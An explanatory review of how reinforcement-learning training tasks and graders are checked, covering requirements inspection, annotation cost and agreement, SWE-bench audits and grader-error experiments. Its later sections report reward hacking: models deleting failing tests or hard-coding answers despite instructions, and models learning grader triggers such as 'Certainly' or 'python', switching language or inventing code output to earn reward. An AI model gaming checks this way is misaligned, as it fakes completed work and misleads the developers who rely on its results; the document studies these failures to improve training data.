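# Checking reinforcement-learning tasks when there are too many for people to read

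## Training tasks, graders and requirements inspection

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers began with mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check, and have since added office work, web browsing and other jobs that a model does through software tools. Every task needs a written instruction and a way to score attempts, and either can be wrong. Software engineers have had a similar problem since the 1970s with the documents that specify what a program should do. One of their solutions was requirements inspection, in which several people read a specification closely, under fixed rules, to find its defects before anyone builds from it. Inspection suits a handful of documents, but training sets now hold tens of thousands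 of tasks, and some hold close to a million.

### One task from statement to reward

A task here means one unit of training. It has a task statement (the model's instructions), an environment in which the model can act, and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. Usage varies in the industry. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, treat the environment as separate from the task but admit the boundary is fuzzy.

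SWE-bench is a collection of programming problems from public Python projects. It exists to test models, but coding tasks for training follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one task as an example of a good one. The task statement is a user's bug report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The user passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function named `kernS` and got an error about an unassigned variable. The environment is SymPy's code from before the developers fixed the bug. The model searches the files, edits them and submits a patch.

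The model has no access to the grader, which runs two sets of tests from the project. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. In this example, the new test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, and they catch a patch that repairs `kernS` but breaks something else. In training, a patch that passes every test would typically receive a reward of 1, and any other patch would receive 0. The developers' fix is the reference solution, a known answer that the grader should accept.

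Researchers call the model in training the policy, and one complete attempt at a task a rollout. The policy makes a group of rollouts on each task, and the share that the grader accepts is the task's pass rate. In methods of the GRPO family (group relative policy optimisation), the update depends on how each rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

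A positive advantage makes the choices in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the pass rate is p, a success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which is larger when successes are rarer. A single pass among 64 rollouts gets about +7.9.

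If all the rollouts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the task and the compute is wasted. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Some training runs add other terms to the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a penalty for long answers, which can give rollouts different rewards even when all of them are correct.

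Reflection's run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks from a pool of nearly one million tasks, or roughly a hundred per task on average. People can look at only a small fraction of the resulting scores.

### Four common defects

The `kernS` statement matches its tests, but many tasks have mismatches between the two, which fall into a few recognisable types. The definitions below largely follow OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a harder benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro.

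- An underspecified statement omits something that the grader requires and the reader cannot reasonably infer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the case of a SymPy change that fixed three faults in one function: the statement describes one fault and the tests cover all three. A misleading statement goes further and points the model towards behaviour that the tests contradict.
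- An ambiguous statement leaves an informed reader with more than one interpretation. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something, which leaves open whether there is a bug at all.
- Over-strict tests reject correct solutions because they demand unstated details. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name absent from the statement, so a working solution under any other name fails.
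- Low-coverage tests accept incomplete or wrong solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, show a machine-written grader for a Scala bug that only searched the source files for expected snippets of code, so a patch with the right-looking lines and faulty logic could pass.

The types overlap, and OpenAI's human reviewers often put several labels on one task. In the scikit-learn task, the hidden test also requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the developers settled in a discussion that the model cannot read. This could be labelled a vague statement or an over-strict test, and the repair could be to add the wording to the statement or to loosen the test. For training, whether the grader rejects good work or rewards bad work matters more than the label. Vague statements and over-strict tests cause the first error, and low test coverage causes the second.

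Even the `kernS` test could accept a wrong patch, one that returned the right answer for the string being tested but left the fault in place for every other input. The annotator gave the test the best possible mark, but the rubric asked whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Annotators could report tests that were easy to game only in a free-text field.

Much of the trouble comes from reusing material that people wrote for each other. OpenAI points out that bug reports and code changes in open-source projects come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and that the tests accompanying a change were written to check that particular change, not to serve as a neutral standard for every possible solution. Developers of training sets look for the same faults. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model, mentions a review of coding tasks for insufficient coverage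 and overly restrictive checks.

### Requirements inspection

Michael Fagan developed the inspection procedure at IBM in the early 1970s and published it in 1976. In *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002), he recalls that a requirements specification counted as finished once the responsible people had signed it off. They often signed because the deadline had arrived and rarely understood the contents clearly, but development went ahead anyway. His remedy was an organised reading solely to find defects. He reports that when he let a meeting pursue even one other aim, it found markedly fewer defects.

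NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) defines a formal inspection by its steps: planning, overview, preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. A NASA handbook page, *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, describes each step.

A moderator plans the inspection by checking that the document is ready, choosing inspectors with a stake in it, and limiting the material to what they can cover in a meeting of at most two hours. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) reports that teams at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had three to eight people and that the recommended limit was 40 pages. If the inspectors lack background, the document's author or another expert gives them an overview.

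Each inspector then reads the document alone, marks possible defects and tells the moderator how long the reading took. The moderator can postpone the meeting if people have not prepared. At the meeting, one inspector, the reader, takes the group through the document a portion at a time. The group decides whether each suspected defect is real and how serious it is, a recorder keeps the list, and the author answers questions. During rework, the author must correct every major defect but can decide whether to correct minor ones. In follow-up, the moderator and author confirm the corrections and check that the changes have not introduced new defects. Managers stay out of the meeting so that nobody can use the defect count against the author.

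NASA's procedure relies on checklists, but Fagan eventually dropped his because many items were mechanical faults that software tools could catch. He preferred to save people's attention for defects that a computer could find only with great effort.

The procedure depends on four working assumptions:

1. There are few documents, since one meeting gets through some 40 pages.
2. Several people read each document closely.
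3. The author is within reach, both to explain what a passage meant and to rewrite it.
4. Whoever builds from the document is cooperative: they try to do what the author intended, and ask when they cannot tell.

The fourth is an inference from the setting. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, everyone at the meeting had to have a vested interest in the product, and the engineers who took over the document worked on the same project. An inspector in that position looks for passages that a well-meaning colleague could misread, and gives much lower priority to loopholes that only a colleague acting in bad faith would use.

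### Where training tasks come from

Mined tasks come from the history of real software. A pipeline takes a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review, and uses the linked bug report as the task statement, the earlier code as the environment, the accompanying tests as the grader and the change itself as the reference solution. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) began with about 580,000 candidates and narrowed them with automatic filters, but no person verified the individual tasks. Chen and colleagues started from 33.3 million pull requests, and their software agent wrote new tests when the originals were awkward to run. They acknowledge that some of the resulting statements are ambiguous or incomplete and that some tests do not match their statements. The pipeline in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also regenerates the statements.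 An inspector who wants to ask the author about a task would therefore have to question either a stranger who once wrote to a project's maintainers or a language model.

A language model does most or all of the writing for synthetic tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a model invent applications such as online shops, then write the tasks, the database, the tools and the checking code for each. *AgentMercury* (2026) does something similar with simulated companies. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), each valid task becomes a seed for the next, harder round. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training the model itself to construct tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness, but says its ability to do this is still far from perfect.

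Templated tasks come from a program that fills in a pattern. *RLVE* (2025) defines them with an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In its sorting example, the template is an instruction to sort an array in ascending order, the generator produces random arrays, and a higher difficulty setting makes them longer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of such programs covering algebra, logic, games and other subjects. Each program can produce a practically endless supply of tasks, so the number of tasks means little, but a person can still read the program.

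| Source | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues | Mined | 32,079 tasks from 3,617 code repositories, plus over 120,000 with model-written statements |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Mined | Over 100,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mined | 807,693 from over 52,000 repositories |
| Wang and colleagues | Synthetic | 10,000 in 1,000 applications |
| *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* | Synthetic | 37,484 from 639 seeds |
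| *AgentMercury* | Synthetic | 43,300 in 4,326 simulated companies |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Templated | Over 100 generators, unlimited tasks |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mined, synthetic and bought | Nearly 1 million, after filtering several million |

A training run may use only some of the tasks in a set. The agent in *AgentMercury* saw 3,200 tasks over 200 training steps, about 7% of the total, so a reviewer who read every task would mostly have read tasks that the run never used.

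### What a task costs, and why quality control is the bottleneck

Labs also buy tasks from specialist companies. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The terminal tasks in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* involved no human authoring and cost about five cents each, or roughly $1,900 for all 37,484.

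The two prices cover different things, because part of a vendor's fee pays for supervision and quality assurance. Reflection found that vendors' tasks were good and difficult but expensive, and that open-source tasks needed extensive filtering before large-scale training.

One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling was "the number one bottleneck". Managing experts and checking their work, including whether contractors had quietly used a language model to do the writing, was harder than finding them. Graders needed many rounds of revision before they held up against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. Another founder said the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required standard. Founders who sell tasks have an interest in describing quality as scarce and difficult, but a researcher at one of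 the newer labs, which buy tasks, gave much the same account.

A bad task wastes computing as well as its purchase price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. That is more than even an expensive task usually costs to buy, and about 48,000 times the price of a five-cent task.

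## What close human reading costs and what it finds

### Inspections at JPL and NASA

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* covers 203 inspections held on five Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) projects between 1987 and 1990. The average inspection involved 5.2 people, covered 35.4 pages and took 27.7 staff hours, including the time to correct defects. That is about 47 minutes of staff time per page. The average inspection turned up 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones. Each defect took an average of 1.1 hours to find and another half hour to fix and check. JPL considered this a small amount of time, because recent projects had spent 5 to 17 hours on each defect they fixed during formal testing.

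Only 23 of the 203 inspections covered requirements documents, but these had the most defects per page. JPL's fitted curve gives about 1.7 per page for requirements and 0.3 for source code. Teams found fewer defects per page when they inspected more pages at once. Single-reviewer audits of code found about a third as many defects per page as team inspections did, even though the audited code was all new and presumably had more defects to find.

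NASA turned its early records into guidelines on team size, meeting length and page rate (the number of pages a team covers per hour of meeting). In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) checked these guidelines against data from several NASA centres. In inspections up to 1994, teams that kept to the recommended page rate found 15.6 defects on average, while other teams found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended rate, so this is weak evidence that pace had stopped mattering. Shull and Seaman call their results preliminary. Their previous analysis had found that the guideline still worked on newer projects, but that effect disappeared when they corrected errors in the recorded meeting lengths.

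Across the two periods combined, teams that kept to the page rate found more defects per page but spent more hours on each. Teams of six to eight reviewers found the most defects, while teams of one to four required the least effort. Shull and Seaman doubted that any set of guidelines could make inspections as thorough as possible while also minimizing effort.

### Ambiguities that readers miss

The JPL and NASA records include only the defects that inspectors found, so nobody knows how many they missed. In *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) measured how many defects of one kind inspectors missed, using controlled experiments with students at two German universities.

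One of their examples shows why ambiguity is hard to spot. Under a requirement for a water tank, the system had to stop the pumps whenever the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so the condition could refer to the mean over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had a choice. With large, rapid waves in the tank, the water could then rise dangerously high without triggering the shut-off, because each trough would briefly bring the level below the limit. The grammar of the sentence does not reveal the problem. In one document that Kamsties had studied, 54 ambiguities depended on this sort of technical context and only 4 on language alone.

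Three reviewers who spent a total of 4.5 hours found 18% of the ambiguities in the requirements using a general checklist and reading procedure. With a technique tailored to the domain, they found 25% in the same time. People who translated the requirements into a formal model noticed only 9%, because they had to give every sentence a single meaning and often picked one without realising they were choosing.

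Kamsties and colleagues were not alarmed, because people in the modelling experiment interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly anyway. The subjects were students, and the study did not test the effect of a group meeting, so a full inspection by experienced engineers might do better. But even an experienced reader who has settled on one meaning has no reason to mark the sentence as ambiguous, and a checklist question such as "is the requirement ambiguous?" is little help.

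The most effective remedy they cite is to ask several people to explain what the same requirements mean and compare their answers. They say this is practical only for small sets.

### Screening SWE-bench by hand

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, it also had several people read each text, but it asked them to rate the text's clarity, which is quicker than writing out an interpretation and comparing it with other people's. OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, first testing each candidate on 50 tasks that its own engineers had carefully labelled. Three people then separately labelled each of 1,699 randomly drawn tasks, for a total of 5,097 readings.

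OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked each annotator to imagine an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but cannot ask for clarification. Annotators had to ignore the discussion below the bug report, since the model would not see it. They rated the task statement from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand). They then studied the reference solution and the tests, and rated, on a similar scale, how likely the tests were to reject other valid solutions. They had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters.

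OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified statement and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct work. With other major problems included, 68.3% of the tasks failed. About 540 passed, and 500 of these became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous. If three annotators make mistakes independently and each wrongly flags one sound task in ten, the rule rejects 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound tasks. But it also catches more real defects. If each annotator notices 60% of the defective tasks, the three together notice 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. A benchmark that needs only 500 good tasks can reasonably discard many sound ones to catch more defects.

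*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the labelling took 2,265 hours. That comes to 80 minutes per task examined and four and a half hours per task kept.

The team that built SPICE, an automated labelling tool, had first tried to repeat OpenAI's labelling by hand. Seven software-engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional development experience, applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks in the same format. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and agreeing on how to treat borderline cases. Two people then labelled each task. Each reading took 20 to 40 minutes, and an annotator new to a project often needed up to two hours to learn its structure first.

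The work took 882 person-hours over seven weeks, or 1.05 hours per task. All the annotators reported significant burnout. At the end, Oliva and colleagues decided the labels were too inconsistent to justify the effort.

### How far reviewers agree

Two annotators can agree on most tasks simply because most tasks are fine and both usually say so. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

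The expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result from randomly shuffling all the labels among the tasks. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By convention, researchers do not rely on labels with an alpha below about 0.67 and call agreement substantial at 0.80 or above.

Suppose two people label 100 tasks, and 40 of their 200 labels are "underspecified". If the labels were shuffled, the two labels on a task would differ with probability 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.32. If the annotators disagree on 24 tasks, they agree 76% of the time, but alpha is only 1 − 0.24/0.32, or about 0.25. In this case, both annotators flagged 8 tasks, and only one flagged each of the other 24. Discarding every task with at least one flag would remove 32. For alpha to exceed 0.67 with the same mix of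 labels, they could disagree on at most 10 tasks.

Oliva and colleagues calculated alpha every week, after reducing the four-point ratings to acceptable (0 or 1) and unacceptable (2 or 3). It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the clarity of the statement and from −0.012 to 0.39 for the tests. Alpha was similarly low for OpenAI's annotators. Oliva and colleagues report it as 0.41 for the tests and, for clarity, as 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another, without explaining the difference. Both clarity values are far below the threshold.

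Labellers seem to agree more when they know the project. Agreement about tests was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a Python library that the team had discussed at length. It was lowest in the week they labelled tasks from SQLGlot, which they did not know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale labelling would need developers who actively contribute to each project. A moderator to settle disagreements would have added another 25% to the hours.

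Annotators can agree much more often if the questions are more concrete, so that they can look up the answer instead of judging whether something is "clear enough". In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two people label all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym's main set for whether the bug report matched the code change. The two annotators reached 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure that also corrects for chance, and found a mismatch in 44.3% of the tasks. Under the study's rules, a bug report was incomplete if a maintainer of the project had asked the reporter for missing information, or if the later discussion had changed what the reporter was asking for.

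People can apply such rules consistently and still miss defects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked SWE-Gym by running code. Two language models looked for details in the tests that the task statement left open, then wrote alternative fixes that followed the statement but handled those details differently. A task counted as defective if its tests rejected an alternative fix that the models considered reasonable. This check found defects in 82% of the 726 tasks that the *PAIChecker* annotators had marked because the tests or the code change went beyond the bug report. It also found defects in 37% of the 1,149 tasks without such a mark, or about 425.

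The count of 425 missed tasks depends on what the models classified as reasonable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 cases without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 of them both agreed that the statement left the detail open. The true number may therefore be lower than 425, but it is unlikely to be small.

### Defects that survived the screening

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of what careful reading leaves behind, because several groups have since examined it again.

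Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judged 14 invalid. They were deliberately strict, and counted one task as invalid because the bug report complained about negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. Wang, Xu and He read all 500 tasks along with the discussions around the original code changes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave all 500 to two language models and counted a task only if both models flagged its tests as rejecting some reasonable correct fix.

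| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged defective | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that the top five systems failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% |
| Wang, Xu and He | All 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500, using language models | 117 | 23% |

The four audits used different definitions, so the figures in the last column do not measure the same thing. OpenAI found faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4% of those it audited. In 49 of them the tests enforced an implementation detail, in 26 they checked for functionality that was not in the statement, and 7 had other faults. OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% cannot be extended to the rest of the benchmark. The whole benchmark has at least 82 faulty tasks, and there could be more among the 362 that the audit did not cover.

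Brand and Denain reached their lower figure by assuming that defects are concentrated in tasks that most systems fail. This assumption is risky with public code, because a model may remember the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, is now labeled "Flawed" but still quotes the estimate of 5 to 10%.

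The highest figure comes from language models, but Aggarwal and Hu have some evidence for it. On tasks whose status was already known, the two model judges together flagged 89% of the defective ones and 4% of the sound ones. These were mostly clear cases, including many on which all three of OpenAI's annotators had agreed, so the error rates on borderline tasks are probably higher. Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of the failed patches passed. Passing a looser test does not prove that a patch is correct, but the gap suggests that many of the flags were right.

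Human screening seems to have removed some kinds of defect much better than others. Wang, Xu and He applied the same defect categories to Verified and to SWE-Gym, which had no such screening. Tests required exact wording or values absent from the bug report in 15.9% of SWE-Gym tasks, compared with 0.2% in Verified. Bug reports were incomplete in 14.0% of SWE-Gym tasks and 3.6% of Verified tasks, and code changes did more than the report asked in 17.6% and 4.4%. The share of tasks whose reference solution was itself faulty, because it introduced a new bug or only partly fixed the problem, was about 6% in both. The comparison is rough because the two collections come from different projects. Still, the pattern fits the information the annotators had, since they could compare the tests with the bug report, but a faulty reference solution often comes to light only when the project later corrects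 it.

Even the improvement on tests that require exact wording is open to dispute. Wang, Xu and He found that defect in only one Verified task, but Aggarwal and Hu's models put 78 tasks in a category for tests that accept only one of several valid choices, such as a particular message, order or value.

Verified also has many tests that accept wrong solutions, a flaw that OpenAI's rubric did not rate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three coding systems in which, on average, 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. Aggarwal and Hu cite a larger figure from SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. Those tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 systems' patches that had passed the original tests.

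### The price of reading every training task

The main training set from Badertdinov and colleagues has about 32,000 tasks. At the 1.05 hours per task that Oliva and colleagues needed, having two people label every task would take a total of 33,600 hours, or about 17 working years of 2,000 hours each. Oliva and colleagues estimate that manual labelling costs around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks, which would come to about $3.2 million for this set.

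The work would probably take longer than the estimated 1.05 hours per task. The tasks come from 3,617 code repositories in 20 programming languages, or about nine tasks per repository. If both annotators needed two hours to get to know each repository, that alone would take more than 14,000 hours, and the estimate includes only part of that time.

A large AI company could afford $3.2 million, and a hundred reviewers could do 33,600 hours of reading in about two months. At $100 per task, the review would cost far less than the computing a training run uses on each task, which Mechanize estimates at $2,400. Most groups that publish training sets do not have such budgets. For the 807,693 tasks that Chen and colleagues mined, the same procedure would take about 850,000 hours, or more than 400 working years, and cost some $81 million. A synthetic task that cost five cents to make would cost 2,000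 times as much to review.

JPL spent 47 minutes per page, including the time to correct the document. Oliva and colleagues spent 63 minutes per task, but their annotators only judged the tasks, so repairing the defective ones would take more time.

Full human review would also leave defective tasks in the training set. If three annotators reviewed each of 32,000 mined tasks, and OpenAI's strict rule removed the same share as it did from SWE-bench, about 21,900 tasks would be removed, including some sound ones, and about 10,100 would remain. If 16% of those were still defective, as in SWE-bench Verified, more than 1,600 bad tasks would go into training. Full human review is therefore too expensive for large training sets and too unreliable to be the standard for judging cheaper checks.

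## Why an optimising reader makes leftover defects more harmful

Inspection teams could miss most of the ambiguities in a document without much harm, because the engineers who built from it usually guessed what the author meant. In the modelling experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, participants guessed the intended meaning of 72% of the ambiguities.

People guess well because they know things that the text leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a system cancels a timer when a disconnection signal arrives. The wording leaves open whether this applies after the timer has expired, but an engineer can rule that reading out because cancelling an expired timer makes little sense. The remaining 28% could still do damage, as the waves in the water tank show, but someone might catch those mistakes later by running or inspecting the formal model.

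A policy may encode as much knowledge of timers as an engineer has, but training does not hold it to the sensible reading, because each update makes whatever the grader accepts more likely.

### Innocuous and nocuous ambiguity

Requirements engineers call an ambiguity innocuous if all its readers settle on the same meaning, and nocuous if they settle on different ones. The distinction lets a team with limited time concentrate on the nocuous ambiguities. But even human readers can all agree on the wrong meaning. The engineers who read the water-tank requirement all wrongly assumed the minimum level, so the ambiguity would count as innocuous by this definition.

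Agreement among human readers about what a requirement means has little effect on what a policy learns, because the tests determine its reward. Suppose the water-tank requirement became a coding task with a single test, which holds the water at 101 metres for five seconds and checks that the pumps are off. The mean, median, root mean square and minimum are all 101 metres, so a program based on any of them passes. A program that never runs the pumps also passes and earns the same reward as a careful solution, although no engineer would read the requirement that way. If the test instead simulated waves and used the mean level, a program based on the minimum could fail even though every engineer had chosen the minimum.

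The harm a defect does in training depends on which attempts the grader accepts and whether the policy is likely to produce them. Ambiguous wording that people interpret differently does little harm if the grader accepts each reasonable reading. Weak tests can be dangerous even when the task statement is clear.

The policy also gets many tries. If a shortcut turns up in 1% of rollouts, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of including at least one rollout that uses it. If that rollout is the only one to pass, it gets a very large advantage because it is rare. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

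### What each defect rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight rollouts on a task like the one from pylint, whose tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the task statement never mentions. One rollout fixes the bug and happens to choose that name, and four fix it but use other names. Two return the right answer for the example in the bug report but leave the fault in place. The last is simply wrong. The table shows the advantage of each rollout under four graders.

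| Rollouts | Sound grader | Over-strict tests | Low-coverage tests | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, with the expected name | +0.77 | +2.65 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 4 correct, with other names | +0.77 | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 2 shortcuts | −1.29 | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 1 wrong | −1.29 | −0.38 | −2.65 | 0 |

The over-strict tests require a name that the policy cannot work out from the task statement. Four good fixes therefore get the same negative advantage as the bad attempts, and the lucky guess gets more than three times the credit a sound grader would give it. The policy can only guess the name or remember it from the project's real fix, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter, and the update reinforces both.

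Low-coverage tests give shortcuts as much credit as real fixes. The effect is worse on a task that the policy cannot yet solve. If two shortcuts are the only rollouts out of eight to pass, each gets an advantage of +1.73. A sound grader would have failed all eight, so the policy would have learned nothing from the task.

If a task can't be passed even by cheating, it only wastes compute. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes models that, when faced with tests no honest solution could pass, often deleted the failing test or hard-coded the function despite instructions not to. If a grader accepts such tampering, the tampered rollouts are the only ones with a positive advantage. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that this kind of hacking succeeds most readily when honest reward is scarce.

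Faults in the environment can also train the policy to behave wrongly. Auriel W gives an example in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, which draws on several years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models. A simulated sales database returns old records when it is under load. The policy acts sensibly on those records, scores badly, and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

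### Random grading errors

Several studies suggest that training can survive a very unreliable grader. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad attempts and wrongly rejects a share *r* of good ones, at random. A good attempt then earns 1 − r on average and a bad one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − r

With a = 0.2 and r = 0.3, J is 0.5, so good attempts still earn more than bad ones, but the gap is half what it would be under a perfect grader. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the policy still learns if J is above zero, only more slowly. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate.

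One experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. When half the rewards were reversed, which makes J zero, the model did not improve.

This tolerance varies a lot. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Tolerance also depends on how the errors are spread. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing the rewards of whole groups of rollouts lowered performance by less than 2 points when up to 15% of groups were affected, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The advantage formula suggests one reason. If all eight rollouts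 in a group are wrong and the grader accepts all of them, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage stays at zero. If it accepts only one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

Wrongly accepted answers also seem to do more harm than wrongly rejected ones. Gupta and Joshi compare two code-generation runs from *Rate or Fate?*, both with a J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

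Slower learning can also mean a worse model, because real runs stop when the budget runs out. Another study in the survey used runs of a fixed length, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points in a short test.

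### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The experiments with random errors are a poor guide to defective tasks, because a flawed test suite usually makes the same mistake every time. For example, a test that accepts a hard-coded answer once will keep accepting it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers for mathematics, therefore argues that developers need to know the pattern of a grader's errors as well as their number.

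Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers from REASONING GYM, the library of task generators, where a program can always check the true answer. They built particular errors into the grader used for training. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly after training.

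| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
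| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models could learn to avoid wrong rejections that were consistent. They dropped the formatting mark and kept improving. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words. Both models still improved at arithmetic, but each picked up a habit that users wouldn't want.

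Consistently accepting wrong answers did far more damage. When "Certainly" triggered the acceptance, the models could still do the sum, so they kept much of their accuracy, but the reward gave them little incentive to improve. When "python" triggered it, they began writing code they could not run and inventing its output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether rollouts containing a trigger were better or worse than average according to the true answer. They call this the conditional advantage:

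C(t) = average true advantage of the rollouts that contain trigger t

They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative C tended to wreck the model, while common phrases with a positive C kept it mediocre. Rare phrases with a negative C usually died out. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same C (−0.13 and −0.14), but before training the first appeared in 12.8% of rollouts and the second in 5.9%. The model ended with a true reward of 0.02 when the trigger was "reason step by", compared with 0.89 for "let me verify".

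A grader with a lower error rate can even produce worse models. One grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accepted errors in only one direction. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them to err consistently in that direction.

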